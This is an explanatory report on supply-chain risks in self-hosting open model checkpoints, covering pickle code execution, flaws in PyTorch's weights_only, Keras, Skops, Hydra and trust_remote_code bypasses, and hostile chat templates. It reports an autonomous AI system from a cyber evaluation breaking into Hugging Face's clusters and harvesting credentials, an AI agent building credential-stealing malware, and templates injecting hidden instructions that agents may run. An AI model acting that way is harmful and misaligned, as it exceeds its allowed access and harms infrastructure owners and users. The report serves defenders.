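# Supply chain risks in self-hosting open model checkpoints: remote code execution, forked derivatives and serialization exploits

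## What a checkpoint contains and how it is loaded

Self-hosting an open model means downloading its files and running the model on one's own machines instead of sending requests to a provider's service. The files, together called a checkpoint, contain the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, and whatever else a program needs to load them. Most people get checkpoints from a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload or download model repositories. The supply chain is the path the files take from whoever trained the model to the machine that runs it. Strangers can copy, convert, rename and alter the files at several points along the way.

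Hugging Face runs the main model hub, which has grown fast. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, counted around 2.1 million models there in January 2026. When the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face that September, Nvidia's head, Huang (2026), reported more than 3 million models, 18 million users and 200,000 companies on the hub in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned 3,273,389 public repositories there on 26 November. Nobody can review that many uploads by hand. Smaller hubs include ModelScope, OpenCSG and PyTorch Hub, which only points to repositories on GitHub.

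### The files in a repository

Ray's *Deployment Initialization*, a documentation page for a framework that spreads computing work over many machines, lists the files of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. Leaving out the licence and policy texts, they are:

| File | Size in bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | 2,471,645,608 | The weights |
| `tokenizer.json` | 9,085,657 | Vocabulary and rules for cutting text into tokens, the numbered pieces a model reads |
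| `tokenizer_config.json` | 54,528 | Tokenizer settings, often including the chat template |
| `README.md` | 41,742 | The model card: description, licence, stated origin |
| `config.json` | 877 | Model family, number of layers, vocabulary size and similar settings |
| `special_tokens_map.json` | 296 | Markers such as start and end of text |
| `generation_config.json` | 189 | Default settings for producing text |

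The weights take up more than 99 percent of a checkpoint's bytes, but the small files determine which software classes the loading software builds and what text the model reads. An attacker may therefore be able to change what happens on the user's machine without modifying the weights.

Larger models split their weights over several files, with an index that maps each parameter to the file that holds it. Some repositories also include Python files, such as `modeling_*.py` and `configuration_*.py`. For example, a researcher who invents a new attention mechanism has to ship the code that applies the weights, because no installed library has it yet. Older repositories often store weights in PyTorch's `.bin` files, which use pickle, Python's built-in serialization format (a way of writing an object in memory to a file). A pickle file is a small program that can call functions while Python reads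 it. Safetensors, the newer format in the table, holds only arrays of numbers and a description of them.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, classify formats by two separate properties. The first is whether the file stores code objects, as pickle does, or a declarative description, as JSON does. The second is whether the file is self-contained or holds only weights and needs a model definition from somewhere else. Safetensors holds only weights, so the definition must come from an installed library or from Python files in the same repository. If it comes from the repository, the checkpoint still includes executable code, in a separate file from the weights.

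GGUF, the usual format for running models on personal computers, is instead designed to hold everything needed to load a model in one file. The specification from ggml, the software project behind the format, lays out the file as a header, a table of metadata, a list of tensors (arrays of numbers) and then the weights. The metadata includes the chat template, under a key called `tokenizer.chat_template`, as NobodyWho's *whats in a gguf* explains.

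### One load from start to finish

Five programs recur in the evidence. Transformers is Hugging Face's Python library for loading and training models, and Diffusers is its counterpart for image generation. vLLM is a server built to answer many requests at once. llama.cpp runs GGUF files and, according to its introduction, can fetch them from Hugging Face by name. Ollama provides a simpler interface for local models and has its own model library.

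vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face* walks through a load of `Qwen/Qwen2-7B`, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Filled out from Hugging Face's documentation, the sequence runs as follows.

1. vLLM resolves the name, which consists of an account and a model. It tries a local folder first, then the local cache, then the hub. If the operator gives no revision, the request goes to the branch called `main`, the default that Hugging Face documents, which means whatever the owner uploaded last. The content can change here in two ways: the operator picks a lookalike account, or the owner replaces the files under an unchanged name.

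2. The program downloads the files and caches them. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes a small text file that maps `main` to a commit identifier, a folder for each commit, and stored files named after a hash of their own contents. Revision pinning means asking for one commit identifier instead of `main`. The documented lookup for a cached file finds the commit, follows the link and reads what is there, with no step that recomputes the hash. Anyone who can write to the cache can therefore swap the contents and leave the name alone. vLLM, Transformers, Diffusers and llama.cpp all use this layout, so one altered file can reach several programs.

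3. vLLM reads `config.json` and looks up the model family. For a family it knows, it uses its own code. Otherwise it hands over to Transformers, which checks its own list and then a field called `auto_map`, which can point to a Python module in the repository. Importing that module runs it. Transformers does so only if the operator has set `trust_remote_code`, the option that lets Python files in a model repository run on the user's machine. It is off by default. This is the first point at which a stranger's code can run, and no weights have loaded yet.

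4. The program imports the class that defines the model. vLLM picks it from an internal registry and rejects architectures it does not know. Transformers can also take the class from the repository's own modeling file, again only with `trust_remote_code`.

5. The tokenizer loads. It can bring its own Python file under the same option. vLLM also lets the operator take the tokenizer from a different repository, with a separate revision setting, which gives a careful operator a second thing to pin.

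6. The weights load. As Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains, the library builds a model filled with random numbers and then copies the trained ones in. This is deserialization, rebuilding an object from a file. vLLM tries safetensors first and falls back to the PyTorch `.bin` file if the repository has no safetensors version. The uploader thus has a say in which format the server reads, simply by leaving one out. A pickle file can run code at this point unless the loader restricts what it may call. A file in any format can hold different numbers from the ones the user expects.

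7. A user sends a message, the program renders the chat template, and the model generates text. A language model only continues a sequence of tokens, so something has to turn a list of messages into that sequence. The chat template, a small program in a language called Jinja, does it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of two chat models built on the same Mistral base that need different markers around each turn. Unlike the earlier steps, this one repeats with every request. Düzgün notes that programs written in C++ render the template in a restricted engine with no Python behind it. A hostile template can still do damage from inside that engine by adding instructions that never appear in the chat window, and if an agent with access to a command line acts on the model's output, those instructions can end in commands on the machine.

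Loading a GGUF file in llama.cpp is a shorter process. The file holds the configuration, tokenizer and template, and llama.cpp uses model definitions from its own C++ code, so steps 3 and 4 import no Python from the repository. The swaps are still possible, and Ollama adds another place to make them. It builds models from a recipe called a Modelfile, whose instructions set the base model, the template, the system message and any adapter. Someone who repackages a model can use the Modelfile to change its template or system message without changing any weights.

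### Derivatives

Many of the models people download are derivatives, made from other models. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four kinds. A fine-tune is the base model after further training. An adapter is a small set of extra weights applied on top of the base, so loading it requires both sets of files. A merge combines the weights of two or more models. A quantized version stores the same weights at lower precision so that they fit on cheaper hardware. Hugging Face's guidance for uploaders suggests putting quantized versions in a separate repository, which anyone with an account can create.

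Models with their refusals removed, which users call "abliterated" or "uncensored", are in practice a fifth kind, though the hub has no separate relation for them. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported more than 6,500 models with such tags on the hub in July 2026. The original developer rarely publishes such a model, so users usually have to get it from a third party.

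The uploader fills in the `base_model` field that links a derivative to its source. GGUF metadata has similar free-text entries for the author, the organisation and the person who quantized the model. None of these entries proves where a model came from. Comparing hashes with the original can confirm that a copy is identical, but it can't distinguish a legitimate derivative from a tampered one, because fine-tuning, merging and quantizing all change the file.

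### Who attacks, and for what

Siddiq and colleagues assume an attacker who has only an ordinary account on a hub, and describe three scenarios. In the first, the attacker copies a harmless model, adds a payload and publishes the result as an improved or compatible version. In the second, the attacker hijacks a maintainer's credentials and uploads to the real repository, where the badge and download count make the new files look trustworthy. In the third, the attacker tampers with the files in transit or at rest, through a mirror, a proxy or a poisoned cache, while the original repository remains unchanged.

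The study discusses all three routes in terms of Python code that runs under `trust_remote_code`, but the same routes can deliver a pickle file, a chat template or altered weights, none of which needs that option. Files can also change after upload. Düzgün found an uploader who planted files and rewrote their templates days later, so a check on the day of upload would have missed the template that users later received.

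Disabling a malicious repository also leaves copies that people have already downloaded or that other sites host. Hugging Face had disabled all five malicious repositories in Düzgün's report by 29 November 2026, but one of the files was still available from Ollama, with an identical hash and 173 downloads on its page, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German AI news site.

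Code that runs during a load has the same privileges as the program doing the loading. On a model server, that can give it the hub access token, cloud storage keys, users' prompts and documents, and access to the organisation's internal network. Siddiq and colleagues list keyloggers, data theft and reverse shells (connections from the victim's machine that let the attacker run commands on it) as typical payloads. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports findings by the security company JFrog about a fake Llama model whose files were a credential stealer. Fourteen seconds after upload, it ran on the machine where it had been made and exposed the attacker's own API key and database password. JFrog found no sign of any other victim.

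Hugging Face's own breach shows more clearly what an attacker can do after gaining initial access. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset ran code on a data-processing machine in July 2026. The intruder then took control of the underlying node, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. The intruder was an autonomous AI system, and OpenAI later disclosed that the incident had begun in one of its internal evaluations of cyber capabilities, according to Rapid7's *What Happened Between OpenAI and Hugging Face?* (2026). Although the intruder got in through a dataset rather than a checkpoint, checkpoints carry the same risk when an automated pipeline reads a stranger's files and runs the code in them. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models. If the intruder had tampered with them,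 checking the account name would not have protected people who downloaded them.

### Checks and the questions they answer

A model scanner checks model files for signs of malicious code before anyone uses them. Digregorio and colleagues report that Hugging Face runs the antivirus program ClamAV on every upload, lists suspicious imports in pickle files, searches for leaked credentials, and adds scans from two outside services, Protect AI and JFrog.

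Scanners and loaders can use a denylist, which forbids the listed items and permits everything else, or an allowlist, which permits only the listed items. A denylist lets through whatever its makers did not think of, while an allowlist blocks harmless models that use something unusual, and somebody then has to decide whether to make an exception. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting turns on a restricted loader, which will not call any function outside an allowlist while it reads a file. Skops, a format for a different family of models, makes the user review each unlisted type by hand, so its protection depends on how carefully the user does this.

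Most of these checks look for code. A clean result from them bears on one question out of three, and the evidence is much easier to read with the questions kept apart:

- Does loading the file run code? This depends on the format, the loader and its settings.
- Does the repository hold the model in its name? This is a matter of accounts, records and hashes, and a file can be free of malware and still come from the wrong person.
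- Does the model behave as its source did? Altered weights or an altered template can carry hidden behaviour in a file that runs no malicious code at all, and testing for that means running the model.

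## Analysis of file formats: how reading a model can run code

Whether loading a checkpoint runs code depends on what its format can describe and what the loading software does with that description. Pickle is the simplest example, because it normally calls functions as it loads a file.

### Pickle as a stack machine

A comment in Python's source code describes a pickle as a program for a virtual machine, a simple computer that exists only in software. The machine executes each instruction once, in order, until it reaches STOP. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, and no function calls except through an instruction named REDUCE, which is the one that matters for security. The machine keeps its working data on a stack, where instructions add and remove items at the top, and in a memo, which holds objects that later instructions may need again. At the end, the calling program receives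 the object on top of the stack.

The program below prints the word "hello" when Python reads it.

| Instruction | What Python does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL builtins print` | Imports the module `builtins`, finds the function `print` there and puts it on the stack | `print` |
| `MARK` | Notes where the arguments begin | `print`, mark |
| `UNICODE hello` | Puts the text on the stack | `print`, mark, `"hello"` |
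| `TUPLE` | Gathers everything above the mark into one list of arguments | `print`, `("hello",)` |
| `REDUCE` | Takes both items off, calls the function with the arguments and puts the result on the stack | `None` |
| `STOP` | Ends the program and returns the top item | empty |

The word appears during the load, before the user does anything with the result. The same steps could call a function other than `print`. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* identifies these steps as the dangerous ones: importing with GLOBAL (or its newer variant, STACK_GLOBAL) and calling with REDUCE.

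According to Python's official *pickle* documentation, a pickle stores functions by name only, without their code, so an attacker has to build on functions that the victim's machine already has. This limit offers little protection, because Python itself includes functions that run text as code. In Hugging Face's demonstration, a file prints a message as it loads and then returns the original data intact, so the victim's program carries on normally.

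### How `__reduce__` puts the call into the file

Pickle needs function calls because some objects can't be rebuilt just by copying their fields. A tensor, for example, may have to reserve memory and fill it from another file. A Python class can handle this with a method named `__reduce__`, which returns a function and its arguments. When someone saves the object, Python runs the method and writes the function's name and arguments into the file. When someone loads the file, Python calls that function to rebuild the object. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a tensor class whose `__reduce__` returns a function for reading weights and the name of the file to read.

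An attacker writes a class whose `__reduce__` returns some other function. If it returned `print` and the word "hello", saving the object would produce essentially the program in the table. The file contains only the function's name and its arguments, so the attack works even on a machine that doesn't have the attacker's class.

All this applies to PyTorch files because `torch.save` uses pickle by default. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a file saved by version 1.6 or later is normally a ZIP archive. Its `data/` folder holds the raw numbers, and `data.pkl` holds the pickle that assembles them into named tensors. Nearly all the bytes in a large checkpoint are therefore plain numbers, but the loader must execute the small pickle before it can use them.

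### The allowlist behind `weights_only`

The obvious place to stop an attack is the import. Python's standard unpickler uses a method called `find_class` to turn names in the file into Python objects, and programmers can override this method to refuse some names. PyTorch has its own restricted unpickler, which `torch.load` uses when the caller sets `weights_only=True`.

According to the comments in PyTorch's *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, the restricted loader looks names up in a fixed dictionary instead of importing them. The dictionary contains tensor and storage types, the functions that rebuild tensors, and a few harmless containers such as ordered dictionaries. A file that references `print` fails at the first instruction in the table above, because `print` is not in the dictionary. The loader also restricts instructions that modify objects. For example, the instruction that sets attributes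 works only on a few listed types. A later version of the code lets users add classes they trust.

PyTorch added the `weights_only` option in version 1.13, in 2022, according to Kellas and colleagues. It became the default in version 2.6, except when the calling program supplies its own pickle module. An operator who cannot edit that program can force the restriction on for every `torch.load` call by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`. When a file refers to something that is not on the list of allowed names, PyTorch shows an error message with two remedies, turning the restriction off or adding the missing name to the list. It recommends either remedy only for files from a trusted source. Some harmless models need unlisted functions, and some libraries turn the restriction off for their users so that these models will load.

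### Flaws in `weights_only`

For more than two years nobody published a way past the setting. Then Zhou and Song, two security engineers at Alibaba Cloud, noticed that `torch.load` still accepted TorchScript files with `weights_only=True`. TorchScript, another PyTorch format, stores a model as a program for PyTorch's own engine. In *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* (2025), they report finding several vulnerabilities in that engine and using them to achieve remote code execution. The pickle dictionary did not stop the attack because it used TorchScript instead.

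The flaw has the identifier CVE-2025-32434 (CVE numbers identify publicly disclosed vulnerabilities). NVD's *CVE-2025-32434 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists version 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and 2.6.0 as the fix. Version 2.6.0 was also the first to turn the restriction on by default, so the users exposed by the flaw were those who had followed PyTorch's advice and switched it on by hand in an older version.

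Zhou also found the next two flaws, which PyTorch fixed in version 2.10.0 under a single identifier, CVE-2026-24747. OSV (2026), a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, describes both as missing checks in the restricted unpickler. The unpickler applied instructions meant for dictionaries to objects of other types, and it did not compare the number of elements a file declared with the amount of data in the archive. Either flaw can corrupt the program's memory, and an attacker who controls the corruption may be able to run code.

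Users remain exposed until they install a fix. In June 2026, *CVE-2026-24747*, a page in the Debian Linux security tracker, still listed the PyTorch packages in two Debian releases as vulnerable. One of these packages was version 2.6.0, which had the safer default and the fix for the TorchScript flaw, but not the fix for the memory errors.

A third report, *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026), closely resembles part of the second. It describes a file that declares a large tensor but supplies very little data. PyTorch allocates a small block of memory but returns a tensor that lets the program read and write far beyond it. Cherny, a researcher at the security company Cato Networks, reported this in December 2025. The vendor closed the report as out of scope on 29 January 2026, two days after the advisory for CVE-2026-24747 appeared.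 Cherny's account does not mention that advisory or name an affected version, so it may describe the same bug or a separate one that remains open. Anyone relying on the restriction should at least use version 2.10.0 or later.

The evidence for a fourth route is thinner. *Is PyTorch's 'Safe' Loading Setting Actually Safe?*, a Comparitech security newsletter, summarizes a talk at Black Hat Asia 2026 in which researchers reached a memory flaw through TorchScript files despite `weights_only=True`. They demonstrated the exploit chain against a live installation of OpenSearch, a search server. The summary gives neither a CVE number nor a list of affected versions, so it is unclear how far this goes beyond the 2025 flaw.

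The attackers in these reports avoided the dictionary by using another format or exploiting errors in the compiled code that handles tensors. None of the reports describes a forbidden function that the dictionary let through. The setting therefore stops the simple attack, which takes a few lines of Python. The remaining attacks need much more skill, and often some knowledge of the victim's exact software version.

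In October 2025 PyTorch added to its documentation that the restriction does not prevent a file from crashing the machine or exhausting its resources, and that memory corruption may still be possible. Memory can also be corrupted later, when the user's own code processes an unexpected tensor that loaded without error. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* states that models are programs and that running an untrusted one is equivalent to running untrusted code.

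### Keras and Skops: models described in JSON

A format that stores only a description of a model should be safer than pickle, which stores a program. Python's documentation appears to support this, since it notes that reading untrusted JSON does not in itself create a way to run code. But a loader still has to turn the JSON into a working model, and that step could run code.

Digregorio and colleagues examined two projects that take this step and advertise its safety. Keras is a deep-learning library whose `.keras` files are ZIP archives containing a JSON description of the model. Its `safe_mode` option blocks Lambda layers, which can carry compiled Python code. Skops, the format for scikit-learn models mentioned earlier, requires the user to review every unlisted type. The researchers read and reverse-engineered the code of both projects by hand and found three previously unknown vulnerabilities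 in each. All six allowed arbitrary code to run when someone loaded a model.

| Project and CVE number | What went wrong | How the maintainers responded |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, CVE-2025-1550 | The loader did not properly check that a name in the file referred to a layer | Version 3.9 restricted imports to an allowlist of modules, mainly Keras's own |
| Keras, CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | Some functions inside the allowed modules were dangerous themselves, and one could switch safe mode off | Keras now requires an object of a type designed for saving, and blocks several internal functions |
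| Keras, CVE-2025-9905 | Keras silently ignored `safe_mode` for files in its older HDF5 format | Version 3.11.3 applied the restrictions to the older format |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54413 | The check examined an object's stated type but not the attribute the loader would access | Version 0.12.0 compares the stated type with the real one and shows the attribute to the user |
| Skops, CVE-2025-54412 | The check examined a module name that the loader then ignored | Version 0.12.0 accepts only the module that the loader really uses |
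| Skops, CVE-2025-54886 | When building a model card, Skops silently switched to a pickle-based loader for some files | Version 0.13.0 requires the user's explicit permission for pickle |

Comparing these loaders with the pickle machine helps explain why validation kept failing. A JSON entry names a module and a class and supplies settings. The loader imports the class and creates an object with those settings. Pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes perform the same import and call, so safety depends entirely on how the loader checks the entry before acting on it.

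In several cases the check and the loader used different information. The Skops review function could show the user a harmless-looking type while the loader used something else, so a careful reviewer would have approved the file. The first Keras fix limited imports to Keras's own modules, but a large library contains functions that were never meant to handle untrusted input, and an attacker could build an exploit from them. The remaining two flaws came from compatibility with older files. The maintainers had secured the new loading path but not the old one, much as PyTorch had with TorchScript.

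The HDF5 flaw also led to a disagreement about what safe mode is for. The researchers reported the flaw to Google's open-source security team, which coordinates such reports for Keras. The team marked it as infeasible to fix and said it would no longer treat `safe_mode` as a security boundary, a barrier for which every bypass counts as a vulnerability. After the second Keras flaw, its panel had decided that the option was too unreliable for that role. The team wrote that "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". It added that it did not speak for the Keras developers, who then accepted the report and fixed the flaw.

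The fix closes a real hole, but Google's team is probably right that more will turn up as long as a file can name Python objects for the loader to create. Safe mode is worth leaving on, but a stranger's `.keras` file still belongs on a machine that holds nothing valuable.

Old versions also stay in use for a long time. Digregorio and colleagues checked download counts after the release of Keras 3.9.0 and found that 2.x versions from 2023 still had far more downloads than most of the newer 3.x releases. They present this as a hint, not rigorous proof, that users are slow to update.

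### Expressiveness as a measure of risk

Digregorio and colleagues conclude from the audit that the risk depends on what a format can express, regardless of its notation. The more kinds of object or operation a file can specify, the more ways there are to abuse it. Kellas and colleagues independently explain the difficulty of securing pickle the same way.

XGBoost, a library for decision tree models, also saves models as JSON, but all its models share one structure, which the library already contains. The file only fills in the values and cannot name a Python function, so an attack like the one on Keras would not work here. However, XGBoost recommends pickle for some distributed training jobs that need extra settings, and loading a pickle file can run code.

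ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, falls between formats that store only data and formats that can run arbitrary code. An ONNX file stores a model as a graph of operations from a predefined set, such as matrix multiplication. Scikit-learn's documentation describes ONNX as the most secure of the library's options for storing models. However, the restricted set of operations means that many scikit-learn models cannot be converted, and those that can are suitable for running but much less so for further training. External libraries can add operations, and each addition needs to be reviewed separately.

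Like ONNX, TensorFlow's SavedModel stores a graph of operations and no Python code, but its set of operations is much larger, and some of them can act outside the model. Digregorio and colleagues cite TensorAbuse, an attack in which Zhu and colleagues used legitimate TensorFlow operations to access files and send network messages. This happened while the model was running, after it had loaded, so a check of the load alone would have found nothing wrong. TensorFlow's developers describe untrusted SavedModel files as insecure. The comparison supports the thesis, because neither format contains pickle and the one with the larger set of operations is clearly more dangerous.

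### The byte layouts of safetensors and GGUF

Digregorio and colleagues did not test safetensors or GGUF, the two formats that matter most for self-hosted language models. Both have simple layouts and can express far less than pickle.

| Position in the file | safetensors | GGUF |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 bytes giving the length of the header | The letters `GGUF`, a 4-byte version number, then two 8-byte counts: tensors and metadata entries |
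| Description | One JSON object listing each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end position | Metadata entries, each with a name, a type and a value, followed by each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and position |
| Free-form information | An optional `__metadata__` entry that maps text to text | The metadata entries, including the tokenizer and usually a chat template |
| Rest of the file | The tensors' raw bytes | Padding, then the tensors' raw bytes |

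The safetensors format has no instruction to import or call anything. It also leaves little room for the mismatch that caused trouble in PyTorch, because the standard safetensors library checks that each tensor's size matches its start and end positions before returning it. For example, a tensor of two rows and three columns in 16-bit numbers takes up 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 bytes, so its start and end positions must be 12 bytes apart. Kellas and colleagues note that the format has also gone through independent security audits.

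GGUF has more parts, and the programs that most commonly read it are written in C or C++, where a missing length check can corrupt memory. Whoever makes the file sets the counts and lengths at its start, so the program reading it has to verify each one. *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo, 2025) describes an example from preparations for Pwn2Own Berlin, a hacking contest. Ventuzelo's team gave malformed GGUF files and accompanying manifests to a two-layer inference system. The outer layer, written in Go, accepted oversized metadata fields. The C++ engine behind it relied on the outer layer to check them and copied the text into a fixed-size buffer, which overflowed. Two weeks before the contest, when the team had nearly finished an exploit, the vendor removed the flaw in a large rewrite, without announcing it.

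The oversized field suggests that risk depends on more than a format's expressiveness, since the field expressed nothing and was simply too long. A limited format gives a parser fewer things to get right, but even a list of numbers can be dangerous if the program reading it miscounts the entries.

#### Bytes after the last tensor

A file can contain more than its loader reads. Python's unpickler, for instance, ignores everything after the end of the pickle. The extra bytes do nothing by themselves, but they can make a file valid in two formats, so that a scanner and a loader interpret it differently. The safetensors specification prevents this by requiring the tensors to account for every byte after the header, and the standard safetensors library rejects files that don't comply. Other programs that read safetensors have to implement the check themselves. GGUF locates each tensor by its position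 and has no equivalent rule, so a GGUF file may have unused data at the end.

#### Templates in a Python engine

The chat template is the most expressive part of a GGUF file, and what it can do depends on the engine that renders it. llama.cpp's own engine doesn't use Python, but the llama-cpp-python package, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, rendered the template with the ordinary Python version of Jinja. In that version, a template can reach Python's internal objects and, through them, functions that run commands. This vulnerability, CVE-2024-34359, allowed a model file containing no pickle or Python files to run code on the user's machine. The maintainers fixed it in llama-cpp-python 0.2.72 by switching to Jinja's sandbox, which blocks access to those internals.

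Both programs used the same file format. Whether a hostile template could take over the machine depended on a choice the loading software's developers had made, and the person downloading the model could not easily find out what they had chosen.

#### Metadata that names something to create

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a similar problem that affects safetensors. The company notified the developers in April 2025 and published the details in January 2026. The problem concerns three Python libraries: NeMo from Nvidia, Uni2TS from Salesforce, and FlexTok from researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. All three needed to store complicated model settings and used Hydra, a configuration library that Meta maintains, to turn the settings into objects.

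Hydra's `instantiate()` function reads a class name from the configuration and creates an object of that class with the arguments that follow. The three libraries used it to create their own model parts. However, `instantiate()` also accepts the name of any function and calls it with the arguments in the configuration, just as pickle's GLOBAL opcode looks up a function and REDUCE calls it.

Uni2TS and FlexTok load weights only from safetensors files. In Uni2TS, the dangerous settings came from `config.json`, which is stored next to the weights. FlexTok could also read them from the `__metadata__` entry inside the safetensors file, so that file alone could trigger code execution, which the format was designed to prevent. The format worked as intended, but FlexTok treated text stored in the file as an instruction. Hugging Face's core libraries avoid this by passing only simple values, such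 as numbers and text, to a fixed set of classes.

The owners of all three libraries had fixed them by the time Unit 42 published. Nvidia's fix, in NeMo 2.3.2, is the most instructive in light of the Keras audit. Before calling anything, NeMo now imports the named object and checks the object itself, including which module it really comes from. Hydra's developers added a documentation warning and a denylist of dangerous functions, which they describe as incomplete. Unit 42 found the denylist easy to bypass because it compares names, and a Python function often has several.

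The underlying function later received its own CVE number. CraftedSignal's alert *Arbitrary Code Execution via hydra.utils.instantiate* (August 2026) lists Hydra 1.3.3 and earlier as vulnerable. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-68508* describes the same mechanism and names model metadata from Hugging Face as a typical source of hostile configuration. This could affect many more projects. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face depend on, and almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way. Using Hydra does not by itself make a library vulnerable, and Unit 42 did not report how many of these libraries pass it settings from untrusted sources.

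The thesis about expressiveness predicts the ranking of the formats well, from pickle down to safetensors, but it needs an amendment. It has to consider what the whole loading process can express, including every library that interprets the file's text. The format sets only a lower limit on that. Accepting only safetensors is a good rule that removes the easiest attack, but it doesn't restrict what the software does with the metadata.

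### Possible attacks and actual ones

Code analysis can show that an attack is possible about as firmly as any evidence in this field. Digregorio and colleagues published a file that opens a command shell through Keras, and that one example is enough to show the attack works. Code analysis can also show that a particular repair fixes a particular vulnerability.

There is little evidence that attackers use such holes. Unit 42 had found no malicious files exploiting the Hydra flaws as of December 2025, although the one in NeMo had probably existed since 2020 and more than 700 models on Hugging Face used the NeMo format. Kellas and colleagues know of no real attacks through ONNX or SavedModel, and report that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle. This would be expected if attackers want results for little effort. As long as many popular models come as pickle files, they have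 little reason to spend weeks on a memory error in a GGUF parser, though AI tools that find such errors quickly could change that.

The severity scores in CVE records do not estimate the number of victims. The Keras and Skops flaws scored between 7.3 and 8.7 out of 10, based on how much damage an exploit could do and how hard it would be to carry out. The number of CVE records is also a poor guide to which format is safe, since Keras's safe mode had none before Digregorio and colleagues started looking for flaws.

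## Vulnerability reports: repository code and trust_remote_code

The flaws in PyTorch and Keras let code run from files that were supposed to hold only a model. Some repositories also openly include Python files, and Transformers has a documented option, `trust_remote_code`, that controls whether it runs them.

### How code from a repository runs

If the Transformers library doesn't include a model's architecture, the model's developer has to supply the code. Hugging Face's *Customizing models* explains how to write this code, using a modified ResNet (a type of image classifier) as the example. The developer writes one Python file that defines the settings, such as the number of layers, and another that defines the calculations.

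If the developer has registered these classes, Transformers adds an `auto_map` entry to `config.json` when it saves the model. The entry links a general loading class, such as `AutoModel`, to a class in the developer's files. It can also name the repository that holds those files, which may be different from the one that holds the weights.

On the user's machine, Transformers reads `auto_map`, downloads the Python file and copies it to the module cache, a folder at `~/.cache/huggingface/modules` separate from the cache for weights. Hugging Face's *dynamic_module_utils*, the source file that handles this step, adds the folder to Python's module search path. Transformers then imports the file, which runs all of its top-level code. According to GCVE's *GHSA-9XQ9-36W5-Q796* (2026), a security advisory about the LMDeploy server, this can happen as soon as a program requests the model's configuration.

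### What the setting allows

With `trust_remote_code=True`, Transformers runs the imported repository code with the full privileges of the loading process. It does not sandbox the code, even though an image classifier, for example, needs almost none of those privileges.

Enabling `trust_remote_code` doesn't trigger a review of the repository's code. Hugging Face tells users to enable it only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. Its documentation also advises extra care with custom models, even though the hub scans for malware.

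The permission also isn't limited to the code the user has read. If the owner uploads a new version, the next load may fetch and run it, so Hugging Face recommends pinning a revision. Zaban and Shani (2026), of the security company Zafran, found in *FaceHugger* that the code can even change during a single load. Transformers records the commit the configuration came from so that it can load the remaining files from the same commit. Some loading routes did not pass that commit to the function that fetches the Python code, which then took the latest version. The owner of a respected repository could occasionally add malicious code and remove it straight away, and it would run for users who were loading the model in between. Transformers prints a warning that it has downloaded a new file, but runs the file anyway. Hugging Face's security team acknowledged the flaw, but Zaban and Shani list no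 CVE number or fixed version.

### Bypasses in Transformers and Diffusers

With `trust_remote_code` off, a user can reasonably expect that no code from a repository will run. In 2026 researchers published several flaws that let repository code run anyway, and one that wrote unapproved code to disk without running it.

| CVE number | Software | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, with the `kernels` package installed | 5.3.0 |
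| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers | Before 5.5.0 | 5.5.0 |
| CVE-2026-80047 | Transformers | 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 | 5.17.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers | 0.37.0 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 and CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | Before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-22807 | vLLM | 0.10.1 to before 0.14.0 | 0.14.0 |
| CVE-2026-27893 | vLLM | 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 | 0.18.0 |
| CVE-2026-46517 | LMDeploy | 0.12.3 and earlier | 0.13.0 |

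#### Settings in config.json

CVE-2026-4372 involves kernels, small compiled routines that speed up steps such as attention on a graphics card. Transformers can download kernels from the hub as Python packages. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* reports that Transformers copied every field of `config.json` onto its own settings object, including fields meant only for internal use. One of these internal fields selected the attention kernel. If an uploader set it to a repository's name, Transformers downloaded and imported the package there without checking `trust_remote_code`.

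The developers had apparently realised that attention settings could be dangerous. Transformers discarded the public version of the field when it read a file, but it removed the internal version only when it saved one.

Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, nine days after Pluto Security reported the flaw. Transformers now ignores two internal fields in `config.json` and requires `trust_remote_code=True` for any kernel from outside an official Hugging Face organisation. Pluto Security would have preferred an allowlist of fields to a denylist with two entries. An allowlist could be awkward to introduce, because Hugging Face requires custom configuration classes to accept any extra field and pass it on. The kernel rule is the more valuable change, since it also stops an attacker who finds another way to specify a kernel. To find earlier exposure, Pluto Security suggests searching downloaded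 `config.json` files for `_attn_implementation_internal`, which should not appear in a file from the hub.

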